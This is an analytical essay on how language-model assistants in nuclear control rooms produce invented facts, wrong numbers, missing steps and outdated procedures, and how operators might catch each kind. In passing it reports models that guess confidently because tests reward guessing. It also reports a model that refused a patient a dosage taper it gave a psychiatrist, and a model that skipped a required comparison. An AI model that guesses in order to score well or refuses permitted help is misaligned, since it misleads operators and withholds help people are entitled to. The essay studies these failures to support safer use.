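Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall with questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.1, in its most accurate setting, answered 68 percent correctly and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22 percent of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon knew less but would have given an operator far fewer wrong answers, and its net score was higher, at 54. Going by its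 published scores, it was right on about 59 percent of questions and wrong on only about 5 percent, and it left the rest unanswered or only partly answered.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. It was 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model. The denominator includes partial answers and refusals, so a model can lower its rate by giving more incomplete answers. If a grader marked "50 °C per hour" as partial because it lacked the valve check, the rate would fall.

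Access to documents reduces errors but does not eliminate them. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models in 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, each with several questions and a deliberate focus on obscure information. An automated judge read the sources that the models cited in full. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30 percent of cases with web search and 60 percent without it. Because that model is now about a year old and the questions were meant to be hard, the halving is more informative than the rates themselves, which are no guide to routine look-ups in a plant's own documents.

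None of these counts comes from a control room, and none gives a separate rate for outdated or misapplied procedures. They suggest that missing content is more common than fabrication in free-text summaries and answers, but they are not enough to assign a specific probability to any of the five answers about the vessel.

### Sorting by what an operator could notice

The five kinds describe how a wrong answer differs from the question, the document or the task, and therefore which comparison could reveal the error. A developer would probably sort wrong answers by cause instead, such as a failed document search, a gap in the training data or a reasoning error. Sorting by difference suits HRA better because analysts can take credit for recovery only if there is a cue.

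Grouping wrong answers by cause often gives different categories from grouping them by the cues an operator sees. If the search retrieves revision 4, the answer may cite it, and an alert operator can see the old revision number. If the search retrieves revision 5 but cuts off the first half of step 14, the operator sees the right limit and citation, with no sign that a valve check is missing. A developer would call both search failures. Conversely, the 60 °C limit could come from a badly scanned table or a faulty prediction, and the operator would see the same answer either way.

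Other researchers sort errors by how easily people can notice them. *microbiONT* describes a tool in which a language model writes commands for analysing DNA sequences. Its developers distinguish "loud" errors, such as an invented setting that the computer rejects, from "silent" errors, which run without a warning and can corrupt the results. PulseAugur's *New FMECA framework assesses patient safety risks in AI-generated clinical content* describes a framework in which experts score each type of failure in AI-written hospital discharge summaries for detectability as well as severity. Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder for clinicians to find than additions, because clinicians must remember what should have been there.

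How noticeable an error is also depends on the setting. A computer rejects an invented command at once, but a control room crew won't discover that step 14b doesn't exist until someone looks for it. Some people will also notice a cue more easily than others. An operator who helped write revision 5 would spot the 80 °C limit immediately, but a new colleague might not. The analyst can use the kind of error to identify where a cue could come from, but still has to judge whether this crew would notice it.

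The five questions are also practical because an analyst can apply them with only the conversation and the plant's documents, whereas the workings of a commercial model are usually secret and may change with the next update.

This approach's main weakness is its handling of faulty reasoning. In Kenaston's study, reasoning failures made up 85.4 percent of errors, including cases where the model fixated on one piece of information or reached a conclusion without enough evidence. Suppose a model cites the right procedure and the right instrument readings but blames the wrong pump for a fault. Under the test, the conclusion would count as a fabrication because no source supports it, but an operator who checked the cited documents would find all the facts correct. The five kinds therefore suit look-up questions better than the fault diagnosis that Atomic Canyon's troubleshooting module is meant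 to support.

Sorting by cue can also hide a shared cause. A speaker quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* warns that AI can repeat one error across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognizes it. If a plant's document search still contains revision 4, every crew that asks may get the 80 °C limit. The same fault could produce an old limit in one procedure and a missing warning in another. An analyst who looked only at the kinds might count these as two unrelated errors, although replacing one set of files would fix both. Recording the suspected cause next to the kind is therefore useful, especially when several operators use the same tool.

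## What exposes an invented fact or a wrong number?

A source check compares an answer with the document it cites or should rest on, and it can catch both fabrications and wrong numbers. In the cooldown example, an operator who opened revision 5 would find that there is no step 14b and that the limit is 50 °C per hour, not 60. But the operator needs a reason to look, the right document and enough time. An invented step is more likely than a slightly wrong number to give the operator a reason to look.

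### Why language models invent facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper traces such errors to two stages of a model's development.

The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. It learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text gives someone's birthday once or never, the model learns that a date belongs in the sentence but not which date.

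The paper proves a link between producing false statements and failing to recognize them. Let N be the number of plausible false statements, and use the model as a detector that accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/N. Suppose the detector wrongly accepts 40 percent of the false statements. There are 0.4N of these, each with a probability above 1/N, so the model must produce false statements more than 40 percent of the time. On a test with equal shares of true and false statements, the same mistakes give the detector an error rate of only 20 percent. This is where the factor of two in the general result comes from:

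model's error rate ≥ 2 × detector's error rate − two correction terms

The corrections are small if false statements far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they usually are after pretraining. The paper derives a simpler rule for facts without a pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. A plant's valve numbers and set points are nearly as arbitrary as birthdays.

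After pretraining, developers refine the model, partly to make it invent less. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 30 percent chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know." Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for that answer. Human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so training on their ratings can also reward confident invention.

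Kalai and colleagues propose that tests specify how confident a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90 percent, a mistake loses nine points, and the guess that was worth 0.3 points now loses 6 on average. The AA-Omniscience net score deducts one point per mistake, so guessing raises the score on average whenever the model is more than 50 percent sure. An operator who is about to bypass an interlock would want a much higher threshold than that. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in blaming the tests, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

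Engineering questions show the same tendency. In *PS-HalluBench*, Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) tested ten models on questions about electric power networks without telling them that they could decline to answer. The models' responses were right 78 percent of the time when the question contained enough information, but only 41 percent of the time when it did not and the right response was to point this out. Newer models did better, and GPT-5.4 was right on 87.5 percent of the two types together.

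### What gives a fabrication away

The clearest cue is a failed search. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, asked an AI assistant at Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, for the top five publications on microreactors. It listed four books. One was real but had different editors from those listed, and another, listed with a title and three named editors, does not appear to exist. Nothing in the list distinguished that book from the others, so a reader could discover the problem only by looking it up.

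Trying to use the equipment can also expose an invented fact. If a model names a valve that the plant does not have, operators will not find it in the control system or when they go to turn it by hand. They can discover the error this way without already suspecting the answer, usually before any harm occurs, although the crew loses time.

Asking again in different words sometimes exposes an invented detail, because the detail may change from one attempt to the next, as a model's answers about Kalai's birthday did. Matching answers don't show that the detail is right, though, because a model can be very certain of a wrong answer, as Lybeck and colleagues point out.

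These cues fail in several ordinary situations. Plants name things systematically, so an invented name can look like a real one. If the relief line has valves V-11, V-12 and V-14, few people would question V-13. An invented step may also mention only real equipment. Step 14b does not exist, but the interlock is real, and there may be a key switch for bypassing it. The switch will work whether or not the procedure permits its use.

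Showing that something is absent can also take much longer than showing that it is present. An operator can rule out step 14b by reading step 14. But if the model had written that "the maintenance manual permits a bypass," the operator might have to search several hundred pages, and after ten minutes could still wonder whether the passage was in another volume. Sometimes the operator has no document at hand, for example because they are standing next to a pump or because the model has become the usual way to search the documents.

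A fabrication is like a false alarm in that it asserts something an operator can look up. But a false alarm is only a light and a sound, whereas a fabrication comes with supporting detail, such as a step number, a reason why the bypass is safe, or perhaps a reference. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of patient information, warns that invented references can create a false sense of legitimacy. The detail also makes the claim easier to check. "Step 14b permits it" is more persuasive than "a bypass is permitted", but it is also much easier to disprove because the operator can read step 14b.

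### How a number goes wrong

A model can misreport a number even when the right document is in its context, so a wrong number is not necessarily an invented one.

One way a model can give a wrong number is by misreading a table. Retrieval tools usually cut documents into short passages, which can separate a table row from the heading that gives its units or the name of the vessel. The search may then return the row for a neighbouring vessel. A model can also pick up an adjacent value from the correct row, such as the alarm setting instead of the operating limit.

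Unit conversion can also produce a wrong number. A temperature of 50 °C is 122 °F, but a cooling rate of 50 °C per hour is 90 °F per hour, because the 32-degree offset between the scales does not affect a change in temperature. A model that used the formula for converting temperatures would give 122 °F per hour, which is about 68 °C per hour.

Arithmetic errors can be just as undramatic. Cooling the vessel from 280 to 100 °C at the permitted 50 °C per hour takes 3.6 hours, or 3 hours 36 minutes. If the answer gave this as 3 hours 6 minutes, a crew that kept to the schedule would have to cool at 58 °C per hour, exceeding the limit even though the answer had stated it correctly.

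A number can also be wrong before the model receives it. Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, connected GPT-4o to a laboratory rig in which electric heaters stand in for nuclear fuel. GPT-4o received the rig's current readings and a simulation's forecast, and answered an operator's questions about them. In the published example, the simulation forecast that a requested increase would need 5.33 kW of heating, but the true figure was 5.00 kW. GPT-4o repeated 5.33 accurately, so checking its answer against its input would not have exposed the error. The same simulation run had a larger error in electrical output, which it underestimated by 42 percent.

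### How accurate models are in technical work

The test closest to nuclear calculations is *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), from Los Alamos National Laboratory. It tested nine models on 206 numerical questions based on the exercises in a nuclear engineering textbook. The best, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, got 79 percent right. GPT-5.4 got 72 percent, and a small model, Mistral 7B, got 3 percent.

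An answer counted as right if it was within 15 percent of the reference value. This is reasonable for exercises in which people round differently or use slightly different constants, but it is far too loose for an operating limit. If the true limit were 50, the test would accept 57. On the other hand, the sample question asks for the number alone, and models tend to calculate better when they can write out the steps. The benchmark also has no plant documents, so it does not measure how often a model reads the wrong row of a table.

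Chowdhury and colleagues were stricter, requiring the models' calculations of network conditions to be within 2 percent of the correct value. The ten models averaged 31 percent on these numerical questions, and GPT-5.4 scored 60 percent. On questions about which voltages, lines or generators were outside their limits, the models averaged 22 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 62.5 percent on these but took a median of more than three minutes per question, which is long for a feed-and-bleed crew with about twenty minutes.

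The questions were deliberately hard, and the models had no calculator or other software. GPT-5.4 did significantly better when it was given a numerical solver or verified data about a network's connections, so some of the low scores reflect a lack of ordinary engineering tools. GPT-5.4 is also no longer a current model.

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested a model on an exam that reactor operators had to pass. The NRC's Generic Fundamentals Examination had 50 multiple-choice questions on physics and plant equipment, with a pass mark of 80 percent. The study used the 697 usable questions from 14 exams dated 2015 to 2021. It tested Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model that fits on one workstation, because many utilities can't send plant information to an outside company.

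Without preparation, the model answered 52 percent of the questions correctly and passed none of the 14 examination papers. After training on about 3,600 other examination questions with worked explanations, and with access to a search of US Department of Energy handbooks, it answered 79.8 percent correctly and passed 8 papers. It did better on questions in plain text (83 percent) than on those with a diagram or graph (68 percent). The two groups contain different questions, so the gap does not isolate how well the model reads figures.

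On one exam, the prepared model scored 68 percent, 11 points below its average for that type of reactor, while the unprepared model scored close to its own average. The researchers suspect that the training questions covered some of the exam's topics poorly. They add that an assistant with such a gap would not sound less confident on those topics.

The examination leaves out technical specifications and emergency procedures, the topics an operator would most likely ask about. The study did not measure hallucination either, and a model choosing among four printed answers has little opportunity to hallucinate. An unanswered question scores zero, so the examination rewards guessing, a practice that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

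The testbed assistant is much closer to a control-room tool, but the evidence about it is thinner. Lim and colleagues print only one question and one answer, and no operators took part. They say the assistant recommended increases of 5 percent with 30-second pauses, but the printed answer only advises moving the control rod gradually. They also report that it flagged grossly abnormal inputs, such as negative flow rates, but do not say how many they tried. The example shows that such an assistant can be built, but it provides no error rate.

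### Why the size of an error matters

A negative flow rate is easy to flag because it is impossible, but a heating forecast of 5.33 kW instead of 5.00 kW is harder to catch. People also notice implausible numbers more easily than plausible ones. If the model gave the cooldown limit as 500 °C per hour, the operator would probably notice that the vessel would be cold in less than half an hour. If it wrongly gave 60 °C per hour, an operator who remembers only that such limits are "somewhere between 40 and 80" would have no reason to doubt it.

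An error that is hard to notice can therefore be more dangerous than an obvious one. Thermal stress in a thick wall rises roughly in proportion to the cooling rate, so cooling at 60 instead of 50 adds about a fifth to the stress. The vessel may or may not have enough margin for that. The 500 °C error would be much worse if anyone acted on it, but hardly anyone would. The most troublesome errors are probably those large enough to use up a safety margin but small enough to look normal.

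A small error matters most near a threshold. In the simulator study with stuck level gauges, readings just two and four points above the limit hid the cue for feed and bleed.

Large errors are obvious only to people who know roughly what to expect. An operator who has cooled the vessel twenty times has a good sense of the right range, but may not have one for a chemical concentration that the plant uses once a year, and could accept a figure with the decimal point in the wrong place. Large errors are also harder to spot in units that nobody uses in daily work.

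There is little direct evidence on how the size of an error affects whether people catch it. The proof by Kalai and colleagues treats all errors alike, and most benchmarks mark an answer right or wrong without recording how far off it was. In the nearest human evidence, an interview study titled *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors described checking answers against their own knowledge and gut feeling. One doctor would use an answer that looked right and reject one that looked "very weird." That method should catch a wrong answer of 500 and miss one of 60, but the study did not measure how often it does either.

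### A wrong number compared with a miscalibrated gauge

A wrong number is more like a gauge that reads 20 percent high than like a false or missed alarm, because the operator gets the expected kind of information in the expected form and only the value is off.

Plants use redundant gauges to catch faulty ones. If two flow meters measuring the same flow are each accurate to within 5 percent, like those on the testbed, and their readings differ by 20 percent, at least one is faulty. The same check works when a language model gives a current reading.

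Instrument readings do not expose a wrong limit in the same way. Suppose the model gives a cooling limit that is too high, and the crew cools the vessel at 60 °C per hour on its advice. Every temperature instrument will show the vessel cooling at that rate. Because the redundant readings match each other and the wrong target, they may reassure the crew. Sensors on the vessel might show too large a temperature difference across the wall, but only once the cooling is under way.

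A miscalibrated gauge usually errs by a steady amount that a technician can measure and correct, but a model's number can change with the wording of the question. Lybeck and colleagues asked their assistant three times for the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy used in reactors, and got 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. All three are acceptable at room temperature, but the published value at about 1,100 °C is 125.5, and the assistant gave no indication that temperature mattered. A gauge also comes with a stated accuracy, whereas the assistant qualified each figure only with "approximately".

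### What retrieval and citations can fix

Giving a model the right documents suppresses invention. *DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a manufacturer's complete fault-finding flowcharts, disguised to protect the company. In some turns, a simulated operator reported something that the chart did not cover. The models invented a step in only 2 to 9 percent of those turns, but in 16 to 67 percent they chose a real step that did not fit. That error is a misapplied procedure, and it would pass a simple source check. The model with the fewest inventions, gpt-oss-120B, chose an unsuitable real step 43 percent of the time. Even when the chart did cover the report, the models named the correct next step only 70 to 85 percent of the time.

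Those models were given the whole procedure, but a plant tool has to find it first. Kalai and colleagues note that a model trained to guess still tends to guess when the search finds nothing.

Citations also help by telling the operator where to look. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. A working link shows only that the source exists. Checking that is enough to expose an invented document, but exposing a wrong number requires checking whether the source supports the claim, because revision 5 and step 14 are both real and only the figure differs.

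An early study showed that the first two questions can have different answers. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes a test of five models on 1,200 medical questions. Four of them often gave web addresses that did not work. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 that searched the web, largely avoided this, but up to 30 percent of its statements had no support in the sources it cited. In one answer it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for one type of defibrillator and cited a source that discussed only another type. The dose may well have been right, but a reader could not have confirmed it from that source.

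Models have improved a great deal since then, but the problem remains. *O-Researcher* (2026) compares research agents, which search the web and write long reports, and gives the best system a citation precision of only about 51 out of 100. A tool that searches one plant's procedures has an easier job and should do better, though none of these studies measured that. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) found that showing a small model more of each source was an easy way to make its citations support its claims. This would also help with tables, since a longer passage is more likely to include the heading.

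Software can do part of the checking. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a program that pairs each cited statement with its source, fetches the source and scores the match. This could work very well for wrong numbers, because a program can compare 60 with 50 more reliably than a tired operator can, but it has to compare the numbers themselves. Lybeck and colleagues used a common measure of text similarity, and it rated two of the stiffness answers 95 percent alike even though the only real difference between them was the number.

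Whether the operator checks an answer depends on how much effort it takes. A link that opens revision 5 at step 14 would let them check in seconds, whereas a link to a 400-page manual leaves them to find the passage themselves. Operators might also see a link and skip the check. The doctors in the interview study said that looking into the references gave them a sense of security, and an operator in a hurry might feel some of that security without opening the link.

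Finally, a source check works only if the source does not share the error. If a poor scan of revision 5 has turned the 50 into a 60, the search tool will retrieve 60, the model will repeat it, and a program that compares the answer with the scanned text will find a match. An alarm and a reading that depend on one sensor have the same weakness. To catch the error, the operator would have to look at an image of the original page or ask a colleague who knows the limit.

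## What exposes a missing step or warning?

A source check is a poor way to find a missing step or warning because it starts from what the answer contains. In the cooldown example, the incomplete answer was "Cool at up to 50 °C per hour." An operator who looks up this limit will find that it matches revision 5. If they read all of step 14, they will also see the instruction to confirm that V-12 is open, but an operator who is only checking the limit may stop reading once they find the number.

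*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a reader can delete a wrong statement but has to fill a gap from memory. People can also overlook the gap. In the 1978 psychology study *Fault trees*, they were quite insensitive to omissions from fault trees, which are diagrams made for safety analysis. Likewise, a procedure with a missing step can still look complete.

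### Four kinds of gap

| What is missing | Example | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A step | An answer about feed and bleed covers the injection but not the relief valves | The pressure does not respond as expected, or the step numbers skip |
| A precondition | The cooldown answer lacks the check that V-12 is open | An interlock blocks the action, or someone looks at the valve's position |
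| A warning | An answer gives the cooldown limit but not a caution to stop if the pressure rises | Often only the hazard itself |
| An alternative diagnosis | An answer blames a falling tank level on a leak and does not mention an open drain valve | A reading that does not fit, such as a dry floor under the tank |

A missing step is usually the easiest omission to discover, because later steps depend on it. A missing precondition is harder to discover. V-12 is probably open on most days, so an answer that omits the check will work nearly every time, and an operator who has used it twenty times has good reason to think it is complete. A missing warning is harder still to discover, because it matters only when something else goes wrong.

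When a diagnosis is missing, the evidence may be there from the start, but the operator has to look for facts that contradict an explanation they have just accepted. Models seem to be weak at this task when information is scarce. The OECD's *AI Language Models Fail at Early Clinical Reasoning, Raising Patient Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that 21 models tested by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, failed to give an adequate early list of possible diagnoses in over 80 percent of cases. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that the models did much better with complete information, which a crew does not have in the first minutes of an accident.

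### Why answers leave things out

Summarising is the most common cause of a missing step or warning. The model has to leave something out, and it may drop a condition that looks minor in the text. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six AI scribes and found deletions or omissions in every product.

Length limits can cut an answer short more obviously. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on medical questions with a cap of 2,048 tokens, the fragments in which a model writes. GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the questions written as if by a doctor, and nearly all of those blank answers had used the full allowance. Some of Claude Opus's answers broke off in mid-sentence. Readers can see that something is wrong with a blank or broken-off answer. They get no such sign when a model is told to answer in three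 sentences and does so tidily, but leaves out the valve check.

Retrieval can cause the same gap if the search returns only half of step 14. Even when the model receives the whole procedure, it can overlook part of it in a long conversation. *Output Vacuity (Slop)*, a web page about control-room AI, describes the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models give less weight to information in the middle of a long context. An hour-long accident would produce such a context as alarms and readings accumulated in the conversation.

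The question may also not call for the missing step or warning. An operator who asks "What is the cooldown limit?" is asking for a number, and 50 °C per hour is a reasonable answer. The answer should include the valve check if the operator is about to start cooling, but not if they only want to know the limit.

Gringras found that the way a question was framed had large effects. One pair of questions concerned a patient with ten days' supply left of alprazolam, a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly. When the patient asked how to reduce the dose, Claude Opus declined to give a schedule in all five graded answers. When a psychiatrist asked about such a patient, it gave one all five times. Gringras attributes this pattern to safety training that penalises harmful statements more than harmful omissions. Gringras chose the scenarios to provoke the pattern, and the paired questions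 differed in more than the speaker's profession, so the result is weak evidence of how often a plant tool would withhold something. It still shows that a model can leave out information that it readily gives someone else.

An operator's own theory can narrow the answer too. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, in 21 configurations, on 61 published medical cases. Adding a doctor's list of diagnoses that lacked the correct one made the models an average of 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. Stating that the doctor was uncertain restored the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way. An operator who writes "it's a leak, what do I do?" may therefore get a narrower answer than one who adds "but I'm not sure."

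### How much harm missing content does

The best evidence on harm comes from medical advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and they have since added 1,000 variants. For each case they listed possible actions, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm could come from doing or omitting it. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. In a simplified example, a good plan for a urinary infection includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. A plan with only the antibiotic would lose marks even though it contained no false statement.

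The current version covers 20 language models, including GPT-5.5 and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four clinical tools that search medical sources. Most of the testing took place in May and June 2026. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were missing recommendations. The paper calls these errors of omission, a term that HRA uses for people. Gringras reports that omissions made up 76.6 percent of all errors in the original version, which tested 31 models. Omissions accounted for a larger share of the severe errors in weaker models.

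There are two reasons not to apply the 80 percent figure to a control room. The automated grader was very strict and often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it. Many of the missing items were also counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might reasonably supply without being told. Both could inflate the share, though probably not enough to make missing content unimportant. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models, so an incomplete answer was still usually better than none.

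A follow-up, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), proposes replacing the physicians' ratings with ratings from a jury of language models that judge answers against general harm principles. This would be cheaper, but models have trouble detecting omissions, so a jury without a list of required actions might miss the most common severe error.

Results from studies of AI-written clinical notes are less uniform. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 356 drafts of notes on their own patients in 2024. Omissions affected 64 notes (18 percent) and hallucinations 41 (11.5 percent), but the physicians rated seven omissions and nine hallucinations as posing a serious risk. Omissions were more frequent without being more dangerous overall, unlike in the counts by Asgari and colleagues. The true number of omissions may be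 higher, because the physicians usually reviewed the drafts a few hours after the visit and could report an omission only if they remembered what had been left out.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and had AI models search the 565 resulting notes for errors. Omissions made up 23.1 percent of the confirmed errors, compared with 54 to 86 percent in earlier audits. Much of the difference could come from how errors were counted. Replacing a strict instruction to the reviewing model with a lenient one raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Strict review also seems to reject suspected omissions most often. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), reports that strict review confirmed 6.1 percent of suspected omissions, compared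 with 24.6 percent of suspected fabrications and 32.2 percent of suspected wrong doses. The share of notes with an omission in *One note in three* was 15.4 percent, which is close to Taylor's result.

### A missing warning compared with a missed alarm

When an alarm fails to sound, the operator takes the silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The operator may conclude the same when a language model's answer omits a warning, though Stein notes that the silence may reflect only the limits of what the system can detect. Operators scan the panels as part of their job whether or not an alarm sounds, so after a missed alarm they keep scanning and may notice the falling level. But an operator who asks a language model a question is already searching, and may stop once the answer looks complete. Wu and colleagues observe that "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive."

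The operator may also look for fewer other explanations once a system has suggested a likely problem, which Stein calls hypothesis narrowing. If the answer gives a leak as the cause of the falling tank level, the crew may send someone to look for water and never check the drain valve.

The resulting human errors can differ as well. A missed alarm typically leads to an error of omission, because nobody responds to the condition. Missing content can cause omissions too, but it can also make an otherwise correct action harmful. Revision 5 requires cooling the vessel at 50 °C per hour once V-12 is open. If V-12 is closed, the same action is an error of commission, because it makes the steel more brittle while the pressure cannot escape. The crew would make this error while following a true statement and keeping to the right limit. A missed alarm can occasionally have a similar effect, for example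 if a low-level alarm fails and an operator starts a pump that then runs dry, but the instruction to start the pump did not come from the alarm system.

### Comparing the answer with a list

The companion paper by Fox and colleagues suggests that asking the model afterwards whether it has left anything out is a weak check. They took complete clinical notes and made flawed copies, some with a fact removed and some with content added or altered. They then asked language models to judge each note against the transcript of the consultation. Eight versions of the judge scored the flawed copy below the original 79 to 94 percent of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact had been removed, where chance would give 50 percent. Telling a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts to check for completeness made it flag about 40 percent of the incomplete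 notes, but also about 32 percent of the complete ones.

Models can check a doubtful sentence against the transcript, but when something has been left out, they have no sentence to check. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found the same weakness outside medicine, even when models had both the original and the shortened text. Fox and colleagues report that marking where text had been removed recovered much of the lost performance, but in real use nobody knows where to put the markers.

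Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped expose omissions. The more sensitive of two such methods found 36.9 percent of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the complete ones. Part of its advantage over the eight simple judges came from being allowed to reason at greater length.

At these rates, the method would offer modest protection. If 100 of every 1,000 answers lacked something important, it would flag about 37 of them, along with 56 complete answers. Of the about 907 answers without a flag, 63 would still be incomplete, so the absence of a flag would reduce an operator's estimate of the chance of a gap only from 10 percent to about 7 percent.

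Unlike a clinic, a plant already has a list to check answers against, the numbered steps of its procedure, so software could show next to each answer which steps it leaves out. Nobody appears to have tested this with operators. The software would also have to compare individual actions, not step numbers. Step 14 contains both the valve check and the limit, so a program that looked only for "step 14" would count the step as covered even if the answer gave only one of them.

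People may notice gaps better than models do, or at least no less often than they notice other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions in drafted messages about as often as they caught factual errors, though they missed most of both.

### Place-keeping, templates and the operator's own list

Place-keeping means marking each step of a written procedure as the crew completes it, so that a skipped step leaves an unmarked box. It is a sensible proposal for crews that use a language model, but its effect on incomplete answers is untested. It can help only if the crew marks the written procedure, because a crew that marks the steps in the model's answer will tick every box even if the model left out a step.

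Fixed answer templates are also only a proposal. *Output Vacuity (Slop)* suggests making a control-room model commit to specific values, steps and time frames, mainly to prevent vague answers. A template with fields for preconditions, warnings and other possible causes would also make omissions easier to see. An empty field works much like the markers in *AbsenceBench*. If the model instead writes "Preconditions: none", the omission becomes a false statement, which the operator can disprove by opening step 14.

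The structured template that Asgari and colleagues first tried still left major omissions, and a model may ignore the format. In a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a customised version of GPT-4 was meant to show doctors a comparison of its reasoning with theirs, but it omitted the comparison in 10 percent of the cases where the doctor had answered first. Software that builds the form and rejects blank fields would be more dependable than an instruction in the prompt. Demanding more content can also backfire. If the model lists every textbook cause under "other possible causes", the operator gains little and may stop reading the field.

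The same trial comes closest to testing the practice of writing one's own list before asking the model. Seventy doctors worked through written cases. One group saw the model's analysis first, and the other wrote down its own diagnoses and next steps before consulting the model. The AI-first group scored 85 percent. The own-answer-first group scored 75 percent before seeing the model's analysis and 82 percent after. The three-point gap between the groups' final scores could easily be chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial therefore does not support the idea that writing a list first improves decisions overall. It did not measure whether the list helped doctors notice something missing from the model's answer, which is the reason to recommend that operators write one.

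It also revealed a flaw in the procedure. The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat, and the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of their diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when those diagnoses were not in the chat. An operator should therefore write the list on paper and keep it out of the conversation until the model has answered.

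A randomized study by Wu and colleagues indirectly supports keeping two separate lists. In it, 101 physicians each worked through six cases and had access to GPT-5.4 for two of them. If they had added every recommendation it gave them to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or the model, so the two evidently left out different things. But this result was calculated, not observed, and the physicians in fact left out many of the model's good suggestions.

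A list also takes time. In Everett's trial, among doctors who followed the instructions, those who answered first took about a minute and a half longer per case. An operator planning a cooldown has plenty of time for that, but a feed-and-bleed crew with perhaps seven minutes to spare would lose a fifth of its margin.

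## What exposes a sound answer that does not fit the plant or the question?

Two of the wrong answers in the cooldown example came from real pages. The limit of 80 °C per hour was correct under revision 4, and 70 °C per hour is still the correct limit for heating the vessel up. An operator who opens the source of either answer will find the same number there, so both can pass the source check that catches invented steps and wrong numbers. Signs that the page does not fit the plant or the question are usually elsewhere in the document, in the title, the revision number, the date or the conditions for using the procedure. A tool that displays only the retrieved passage leaves them out.

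### How a real document becomes the wrong one

Some outdated answers come from the model's training data, which mixes text from many years. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on medical questions, including 512 whose answers had changed over time, and all eight reproduced outdated knowledge.

Models still seem to be more accurate on current guidance than on old guidance. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on earlier versions of medical guidelines and found that their accuracy was only 25 to 54 percent of their accuracy on the current versions. This suits a doctor, who nearly always wants the latest guideline, better than it suits a plant operator. A company may modify one unit this year and its twin next year, and the older procedure remains correct for the second unit until it is modified.

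Searching the plant's own documents avoids stale training data, but the search can return outdated documents. Search tools commonly turn the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, then pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days." Both versions are almost equally close to the question, so the search can't reliably pick the new one. It would have the same problem with revisions 4 and 5 of the cooldown procedure.

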